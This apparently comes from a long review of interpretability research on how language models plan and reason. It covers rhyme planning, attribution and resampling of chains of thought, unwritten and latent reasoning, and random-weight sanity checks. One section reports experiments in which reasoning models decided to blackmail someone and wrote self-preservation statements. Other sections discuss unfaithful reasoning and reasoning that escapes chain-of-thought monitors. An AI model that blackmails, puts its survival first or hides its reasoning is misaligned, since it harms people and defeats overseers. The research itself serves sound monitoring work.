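Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". For each pair of families, they averaged the activations over 85 lines from each family and took the difference between the two averages. They added 1.5 times this difference at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better. They sampled 1,000 second lines for each pair. Most models rhymed with the new family about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had written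 "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after the change.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The remaining text, such as "And stood for years, enduring every", doesn't indicate that the line should rhyme with "sick". Yet all the models produced a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made the rhyme more likely. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and already present in models with 1 billion parameters.

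Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether open models store the plan at the line break, as Claude seems to. They trained linear decoders on 1,000 couplets and could decode the coming rhyme word at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break after layer 33 redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% interval 48–78%), though they tested only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break did almost nothing at any layer, but patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme at every layer. So all three models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma used it there.

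In Gemma, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of a line to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but patching all five redirected the rhyme in 46% of samples.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can write towards a rhyme without selecting a word in advance. It can use the activation at "night" while it generates each word of the second line, and assign higher probability to words that leave room for an "-ight" ending. Maar and colleagues count this as planning, since that activation represents a property of a future word and influences the words leading up to it. This is a weaker claim than that the model has already selected "rabbit".

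### Why explanations of single tokens don't add up

One problem with explaining every token of a longer answer separately is the amount of computation required. The natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a single layer across a 4,000-token answer would take about two million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

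Even if the explanations were free, they would leave out the alternatives. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning text and $a$ the answer. The probability that the model gives this answer is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, z)$$

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model might write. Explaining the tokens of one text covers only one term. Suppose a model chooses method A with a probability of 55% and method B otherwise, and is right 90% of the time with A and 20% with B. Overall, it is right 58.5% of the time. If the software happens to draw A, the explanation of each later token will take A for granted. A reader would see every calculation follow from the previous one, but not that the draw had raised the chance of a right answer from 58.5% to 90%.

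Explanations can also mislead about the one text they do cover. Suppose a maths problem has two sentences. The model works out a subtotal, mainly from sentence 2, and then combines it with sentence 1 to get the answer:

| Influence on | From sentence 1 | From sentence 2 | From the subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotal | 10% | 90% | – |
| Answer | 30% | 10% | 60% |

If we count only direct influence on the answer, sentence 1 looks three times as important as sentence 2. Adding the influence that passes through the subtotal gives $30\% + 60\% \times 10\% = 36\%$ for sentence 1 and $10\% + 60\% \times 90\% = 64\%$ for sentence 2.

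Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, automate this calculation. Their method, CAGE, usually treats whole sentences as units:

1. For each generated sentence, an existing attribution method scores the influence of every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or written by the model. One such method blanks out a sentence and measures how much less likely the later one becomes.
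2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the scores for each generated sentence so that they sum to 1.
3. It adds up the influence along paths of every length, with the same matrix sum that Anthropic's attribution graphs use for pruning.

The nodes of Anthropic's graphs are mostly features inside the model, whereas CAGE's nodes are pieces of text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured what share of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an even share of the credit. CAGE did better than adding up direct influences in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and up to 134%. They also deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores to see how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE's ranking did better in all the reported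 tests, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on the maths problems.

The relative gains are large partly because the starting points were low. CAGE's best coverage was 0.635, so more than a third of the relevant sentences still got too much or too little credit. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz call the graph an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. Because CAGE keeps the generated text fixed, it can't show how the answer would have changed if the model had used method B.

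### Resampling from a chosen sentence

The direct way to find out is to go back to the choice and have the model continue from there many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

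For every sentence $S_i$, they cut the text just before it and generated 100 new continuations, each starting with some replacement $T_i$. They compared the resulting answers $A'$ with the answers $A$ from continuations that kept $S_i$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, because a paraphrase shows little about what happens without that sentence. A text of average length requires about 14,400 continuations.

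In one problem, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts five digits of four bits each, for a total of 20. That is one too many, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations with the right answer falls steadily. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal first, and the share jumps. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits.

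An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This misses sentence 13, because the model has only chosen an approach by then and hasn't calculated anything. Across the 20 texts, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step. Once the model has chosen an approach, it usually carries out the calculations in some form.

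Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. In the same example, sentence 12, where the model starts to recheck its answer of 20, affected sentence 43, where it points out the conflict with 19, and sentence 66, where it explains the mistake. Such links make the text easier to follow, but they agreed only loosely with resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention isolates direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

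### Removed sentences that come back

Replacing a sentence once underestimates its importance if the model writes the same idea again later. A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. It applied this method to chains of thought in which four reasoning models decided to blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually disappeared for good after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the outcome. The KL divergence was about 0.001–0.003, which means a shift of a few percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

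Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalisations after the fact. Their results show that these sentences contribute little to the decision, but don't rule out a motive that the model represents in its activations and would act on whether or not it wrote them.

The effect of editing a model's reasoning also depends on where the inserted text comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other texts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A weak effect from a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores its own reasoning.

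Another experiment by the same researchers tested influences that the text never mentions. A 14-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers picked 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first few sentences of each chain of thought, and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. In most cases the rate rose gradually, so the influence could not be found by looking for a single sentence or forward pass where the hint took effect. The bias also showed in the word "Wait", which often starts a correction and appeared 30% less often in the hinted texts.

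### Changing a written value

Arithmetic allows a more exact test because we can calculate the result an altered step should produce. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out long multiplication digit by digit. They changed one number in the working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

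For example, 8493 × 7 starts with 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes the digit 1 and carries 2. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65. When Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4, that step came to 67 and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as a program would if someone changed a variable while it was running.

The final result matched the prediction in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplications. About half of the failures, 1,291, came from shortcuts. In one, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave the product as 7,967,000. It had apparently learned to copy a number multiplied by 1 without using the digits it had just written. A written step can therefore look like part of the calculation even when the result doesn't depend on it.

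The comparison with program variables works best in this setting, where a small model learned to follow a fixed procedure through training. The handwritten sentences in the blackmail experiments had much less effect. Zhu and colleagues tested only one other task, finding the best path through a grid of numbers. They note that intermediate results are hard to identify in more realistic problems.

### Lens readouts over a chain of thought

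*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) applies the Jacobian lens to whole chains of thought. Its method, VERITAS, is designed to detect unfaithful reasoning, meaning text that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. VERITAS divides each text into five equal phases and, for each layer, averages the activations at sentence and clause boundaries within each phase. This produces a grid of phases by layers that is the same size for texts of any length.

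Wang and colleagues then compared faithful and unfaithful texts about the same question. For each cell of the grid, they found the average difference and picked the five words whose lens directions matched it best. The words most associated with faithful reasoning included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". For a new text, VERITAS measures how strongly these words appear in each cell, how strongly each word appears overall, and whether the readings keep changing in the same direction from one cell to the next. A linear classifier uses these measurements to classify the text as faithful or unfaithful.

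The evaluation of VERITAS used 2,320 labelled texts from five datasets. Calling every text in the largest dataset unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time. The reported scores are therefore balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, which would be 0.5 for such a guess. VERITAS averaged 0.749 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B. The best alternatives scored 0.655 and 0.644. VERITAS's scores ranged from over 0.85 on the largest dataset to 0.62–0.64 on biomedical questions. A classifier trained on one of the four smaller datasets kept 88–90% of its performance when applied to another.

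These scores are weaker evidence about internal computation than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues fed each finished text through Qwen3 or Llama in a single forward pass and recorded the activations, but other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of the texts. The lens therefore usually shows how one model represents another model's reasoning while reading it, not the computation that produced the text.

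The classifier can still be useful, because unfaithful reasoning may produce different activations in a model that reads it. In the largest dataset, every answer followed a misleading hint, and the label depended on whether this was stated in the text. A careful reader could often check that from the text alone. Wang and colleagues' language-model judges did badly on the same task, scoring 0.581 and 0.425, but they were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Comparing the classifier with a stronger judge would better test whether the activations add information beyond the text. To learn whether the lens can detect how an answer came about, researchers would have to record each model's activations while it writes its own reasoning.

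## Can reasoning that is never written down be read from activations?

A model can reach an answer through steps that appear nowhere in its text, as Claude did when it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing 21 or 42. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that newer models give overseers less information. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take at most 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure at probably 15–40 minutes on a broader set of tasks, compared with an earlier forecast of 7 minutes by 2028. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect the problem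 to grow because they found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models which predict text better also reason better without writing.

### Where the unwritten steps can go

The simplest case is reasoning within a single forward pass. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model has to compute "Texas" in a layer early enough for later layers to use it.

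A model can also spread its work over filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Each dot adds a column to the grid of activations, and attention lets later columns use results from earlier ones. The model can therefore do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence, because a dot doesn't carry a result back to the lower layers as a written word does.

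Latent reasoning models remove that limit. At certain positions they skip the choice of a token and feed the final vector from one position back in as the input to the next. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describe the update, which in our notation is

$$z_k = h_L^{(p_k - 1)}, \qquad h_0^{(p_k)} \leftarrow z_k \qquad (k = 1, \dots, K)$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ reserved positions and $L$ is the number of layers. With $K = 6$, a calculation can pass through the whole stack of layers seven times before the answer. The vector can also carry far more than a word.

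### Knowing two facts without combining them

Language models sometimes fail at two-step questions even when they know both of the facts needed to answer them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced this in an 8-layer transformer trained on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-step questions built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

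After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact was one of the 95%, even if the first was not. If the second fact came from the other 5%, its accuracy stayed near chance.

The logit lens showed the linking entity at around layer 5, so the first step was working. To see what the later layers did, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer. The map fitted almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that the lower layers had already computed the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output. It fitted much less well for two-step questions.

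In the Dallas example, the lower layers learn to produce "Austin" when the word "Texas" enters at the bottom. When the model has to infer "Texas", it appears only at layer 5, above the layers that map it to "Austin". The upper layers can produce the capital only if training has taught them to do so too. A written chain of thought solves this problem by feeding the word "Texas" back in at the bottom.

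Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model runs the same layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% on questions where only the second fact was unpractised, and to 84% where both were. With real facts in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

Some evidence suggests that large models have the same bottleneck. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which copying an activation from a late layer back to an early one corrected up to 66% of previously wrong two-step answers. But large models are trained on common facts in many combinations, so they probably fail less often than the small model did. The architecture may also be changing. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), GPT-6 Astra is reportedly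 a looped transformer, which similarly passes activations through the same layers more than once.

"Texas" in a readout is evidence of the first step only, because the word can appear just as clearly when the model is about to fail at the second.

### What two large models compute over dots

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that replacing a model's reasoning with dots gave no benefit. More recent models do benefit. Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. Nobody outside Google can record Gemini's activations, so Brauer and colleagues looked for the effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. These are the accuracies without filler and with a helpful amount of it:

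| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts, such as atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since those positions can't attend to a question that comes later. The effect isn't universal, as the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

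Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. When DeepSeek V3 correctly added two numerical facts over ten filler dots, the first number was most readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as without filler, but spread across the dots. The model seems to use the extra positions to spread out its ordinary single-pass computation. When it wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before it wrote that value.

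When the model got the addition wrong, both numbers were still readable but the correct sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, since the correct sum is unlikely to appear in the last layers when the model is about to give a different number. The presence of both numbers is more informative because it rules out failed recall as the usual cause of the errors.

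### Transplanting the dots

To test whether the answer depends on these activations, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one run into another. The questions in the two runs added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the answer implied by the first run's fact rose from rank 96 to rank 11 in the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In a similar test on the equations, the first run's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, but the model gave it in only 6% of cases.

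So the dots carry information that the model uses, but the model evidently has other sources too. One may be direct attention from the answer position to the question. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, 3–4% of attention still took this route when filler was present, down from 15.8% without it.

The best evidence is that transplants had most of their effect at the positions where the first number could often be read with the lens. In the task with two facts and 50 dots, transplanting all the filler raised the other run's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 readable positions raised it by 65, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12.

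### Decoding without an answer key

All of these readings relied on knowing which numbers to look for. Someone monitoring a model wouldn't have that list, so Brauer and colleagues also built a method that uses only the activations. For each token $w$ in the vocabulary and each prompt $i$, it adds up how much more probable the lens makes $w$ than it does on an average prompt:

$$R_i(w) = \sum_{\ell,\,t} \Big(p_i^{(\ell,t)}(w) - \bar p^{(\ell,t)}(w)\Big)$$

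The sum covers the filler positions $t$ and the upper half of the layers $\ell$, and leaves out low-scoring tokens. Subtracting the average $\bar p$ removes tokens that rank highly regardless of the question. A judge model then receives the 50 highest-scoring tokens, without the question or answer, and tries to infer what the model under study was reasoning about.

Without the judge, DeepSeek V3's top two number tokens included the recalled fact in 85% of cases and a chosen intermediate value from the equations in 82%. When the model had to recall two facts, the top two tokens included both numbers in only 35% of cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, this rose to 82%.

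Some of that increase comes from the judge's background knowledge. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers 39% of the time, down from 82%, presumably by supplying the atomic numbers for element names it was shown. Brauer and colleagues take this fall as evidence that the judge mostly selects from the list, which seems fair, but 39% is too high to ignore. On the equations, which use random numbers and nonsense variable names, the judge added essentially nothing.

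The rates also cover only questions the model answered correctly, about a quarter of the total for DeepSeek V3 on two-fact addition. Every task had an intermediate result that a word or number could name. Brauer and colleagues did not test reasoning that may have no such name, such as a plan to deceive someone, or models trained to hide their reasoning, which might use directions that the unembedding cannot decode.

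### Are latent steps necessary?

In latent reasoning models, the unwritten steps have their own positions, which makes them easier to find. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, the two designs whose trajectories Duraipandian and colleagues plotted. Coconut starts as a model that writes its reasoning, and training replaces its written steps one by one with latent vectors. CODI learns alongside a model that writes its reasoning, and training pulls the two models' activations together at a key token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained versions of both designs from GPT-2 small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, each with six latent vectors.

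They first checked whether the models needed the latent vectors at all by ending the latent stage early and forcing an answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent vectors as with six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of their steps to settle on an answer.

This is surprising because latent reasoning had looked very effective on these puzzles. On one set, the Coconut version of GPT-2 scored 98%, compared with 76% for a version trained to answer immediately. Earlier work had suggested that the latent vectors let the model search many paths at once. But Coconut's advantage came from its training data, which included worked solutions that the other version never saw. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer immediately, write out their reasoning or use latent vectors, Coconut's advantage over answering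 immediately disappeared, and CODI's accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points.

Stopping early did change the answers to arithmetic word problems, so the rest of the study used those problems. Even on these, latent reasoning gave little benefit to the models with three modes. Their scores ranged from 2.4 points worse to 5.9 points better than when they answered immediately, and written reasoning beat latent reasoning in all four models.

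### Looking for a solution you already know

One of the problems asks how long Carmen spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the unembedding to Coconut's latent vectors, 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first at some point, in that order.

This interpretation is partly circular. Someone who knows the solution will look for those three numbers, and ten tokens per vector give dozens of chances to find them. They will then see the other numbers in the readouts, such as 20, 44 and 300, as noise only because those aren't part of the expected solution.

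Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore turned the search into a fixed program that works backwards from the final answer and checks that the inputs to each step appear before its result. When a model answered correctly, the program found a complete solution for 93% of problems with the GPT-2 version of Coconut and 65–71% with the other three models. These figures count numbers in the question as available inputs. When those numbers were excluded, the figures for the other three models fell to 8–17%, because their latent vectors mostly contained the results of steps and not the numbers that went into them.

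As a control, the program also searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. It found the best of five such solutions only 2–8% of the time, so the lists aren't so long that they would contain almost any solution. But solutions to other problems use different numbers, so the real solution would match far more often even if the latent vectors merely contained numbers related to the question. A harder test would be to search for wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers.

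When the model answered incorrectly, the program found the correct solution in 24–36% of cases. The gap between this rate and the rate for correct answers comes partly from how the search works, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the readouts track success. The search first requires the right answer to be among the top ten tokens at the end, which is always true when the model answers correctly but true in only 47–56% of cases when it answers incorrectly. Among the incorrect cases that met this requirement, the program must have found the solution at least 43% of the time.

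### Testing a solution nobody supplied

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method starts with the top whole number in each latent vector's readout and lists every simple calculation that could have produced it. In Carmen's problem, 40 could be 5 × 8, but it could also be the earlier 30 plus the 10 in the question. To decide between them, we can change the 8 to a 9 and run the model again. The readout should change to 45 if the model is multiplying and stay at 40 if it is adding.

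The method tries three such changes for each candidate step and links the steps that pass into a complete solution. This reduces the circularity, because a candidate has to predict a number in a run that wasn't used to choose it. With the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of the three tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. I would put more weight on the 67%, because the method keeps trying candidates until one passes, and a wrong one can pass a single test by luck. The rates were up to 49 percentage points lower for Coconut on Llama. They were also lower for wrong answers, by as much as 62 points on GPT-2, so failing to find a solution is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

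The test still requires assumptions about what the reasoning looks like. It can only find arithmetic on numbers that fit in a single token, and it assumes the model will solve the altered problem in the same way. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model goes on to use the number, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that neither of their methods establishes this.

### Removing and replacing latent vectors

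Chang and colleagues did intervene on the latent vectors, in Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They describe the vectors as faithful encodings of reasoning steps, with the early ones as critical hubs. I don't think their results support this:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first one | 8.7% |
| Push an early vector towards the correct answer | 24.1% |
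| Replace them with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

Removing every latent vector left nearly nine in ten answers unchanged, which fits Dilgren and Wiegreffe's finding that models often don't need these vectors. Steering an early vector had a larger effect than removing all of them, but this doesn't show that the model normally depends on that vector.

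The transplants are the most direct test of whether the vectors contain a plan, and they almost never changed the answer. Chang and colleagues emphasise that 48.3% of the transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer, but about half would do so by chance if every transplant moves the model either towards or away from that answer. Chang and colleagues also used their findings to adjust the vectors during ordinary use, which raised accuracy in every setting they report, but by only 0.4 to 1.8 points.

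The encouraging results may depend on how these models were trained. Coconut and CODI were both trained on written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their latent vectors often contain the numbers a person would write. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same readouts may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, which puts less pressure on them to keep their steps close to words.

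## Would the same picture appear if there were nothing to find?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured how often their method finds something that isn't there by searching latent vectors for the solutions to unrelated problems. Many pictures of activations come without such a check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases where heatmaps, decoders, sparse autoencoders and even interventions produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

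In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference between viewing photographs and resting. At their threshold of p < 0.001, about one voxel in a thousand would pass from noise alone, so we would expect about eight of the 8,064 voxels to pass by chance. Sixteen passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

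When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even at a much looser threshold. They had originally counted only groups of at least three neighbouring voxels, to screen out isolated false positives. False positives could still form groups, because the software had smoothed the images and neighbouring voxels therefore shared noise. Bennett, Baird and colleagues report in the journal version that only 60–75% of brain-scan studies in five journals had corrected for the number of tests.

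People often cite the salmon study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although its point was that the correction works. *Go Figure* attributes this misreading partly to the study's only figure, which shows the voxels that appeared active before the correction. Readers tend to remember that figure, and the corrected result appears only in the text.

### Words that appear by chance

A lens readout with 25 layers, 50 token positions and ten words per cell displays 12,500 words. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the model suspects a test, and one word in 2,000 would strike that reader as relevant. Then the expected number of accidental matches is

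$$25 \times 50 \times 10 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} = 6.25$$

If the words were independent random draws, about 0.2% of grids would contain no relevant word, and 96% would contain between 2 and 11.

Real readouts aren't independent, because neighbouring layers and positions have similar activations and often show the same word. The average is still 6.25, but the accidental matches occur in groups. If each accidental word filled ten neighbouring cells, about 54% of grids would contain no relevant word, and the rest would have 13 matching cells on average. A single accident can therefore produce a block that looks like a persistent thought, much as chance produced the cluster in the salmon.

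The words are also not random draws from the vocabulary. Lenses tend to return common tokens whatever the activation contains, and words related to a prompt are likely to appear whenever a model reads it. A prompt about an affair and a planned shutdown could well produce "secret" and "threat" even if the model intends nothing. The rate of accidental matches also depends on what the reader counts as relevant. Someone who accepts "story" and "strange" as signs of suspicion might find one word in 500 relevant, and would then expect 25 accidental matches. The rate of one in 2,000 is therefore an assumption that needs to be checked by measuring the rate on comparable prompts.

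### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

The best-known test on untrained networks comes from image recognition. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, studied heatmaps that are supposed to mark the pixels a classifier relied on. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, working from the output layer down, and redrew the heatmap at each stage. A heatmap that explains what the network learned should change a great deal as the learned weights are replaced.

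Two of the methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced essentially the same heatmap even when all the weights were random. The heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. Integrated gradients were harder to judge. This method multiplies gradients by the input image, so the outline of a bird stayed visible even after several blocks of layers had random weights. But when Adebayo and colleagues took the signs of the values into account, the correlation with the original heatmap dropped to zero almost immediately.

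They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. The classifiers memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones, and Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images similar to those from the methods that failed. Something similar may explain why attention maps still looked linguistic after Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the token embeddings.

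### Sparse features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both trained weights and several kinds of random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, based on the texts that activated them, and used each description to judge which marked tokens in other examples activated the feature.

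In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the scores depend heavily on each token having a consistent embedding, which random layers scramble but don't erase. For example, one feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, a concept the network could not have learned.

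Heap and colleagues found differences between trained and random models, and they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained ones. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. Only the trained model had features that were both broad and well described. The scores also separated trained from random weights better in small models, and earlier studies had found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess. So a high average score is weak evidence that a network learned the concepts in the descriptions, but individual features may still represent them.

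In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. One version kept every feature's direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder. The descriptions of its features were 88% accurate, compared with 90%, and it was at least as good at changing specific facts in the model's answers.

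These baselines are less random than they sound, because training could still change their directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting one, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 58%, and the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

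The comparison is more damaging for tests of whether a single feature matches a concept. In one setting, autoencoders with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When feature frequencies varied realistically, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. They present these results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

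Features can also do well against controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected features that were strongly associated with a particular next token in Pythia models. On separate texts, the researchers removed each feature and checked whether predictions of that token suffered more than other predictions. They did for 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of controls that were active about as often. This is good evidence that many of the associations reflect something the model uses. But although the original selection test had rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features, more than half of the features that passed it did not show this effect when removed. Some of those may have effects that the removal test was too insensitive to detect.

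### Decoders and interventions on untrained networks

A decoder can succeed on an untrained network because the input already contains useful information. Suppose $u$ is a linear decoder that detects negative reviews from a vector $x$, and a random layer multiplies $x$ by an invertible matrix $W$. Then

$$u^{\top} x = (W^{-\top} u)^{\top} (W x)$$

so an equally good decoder exists for the scrambled vector. It can learn which scrambled vectors contain "awful" without any help from the network.

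*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested this with 1,000 film reviews and BERT, an older language model from Google. Decoders identified positive and negative reviews better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same decoders on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead over the random copies grew in later layers and a larger sample might confirm that lead.

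A comparison with random weights can also support a finding. In the same study, decoders predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the final layers, decoding was better from the trained model than from the random versions by about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers contributed something, although much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

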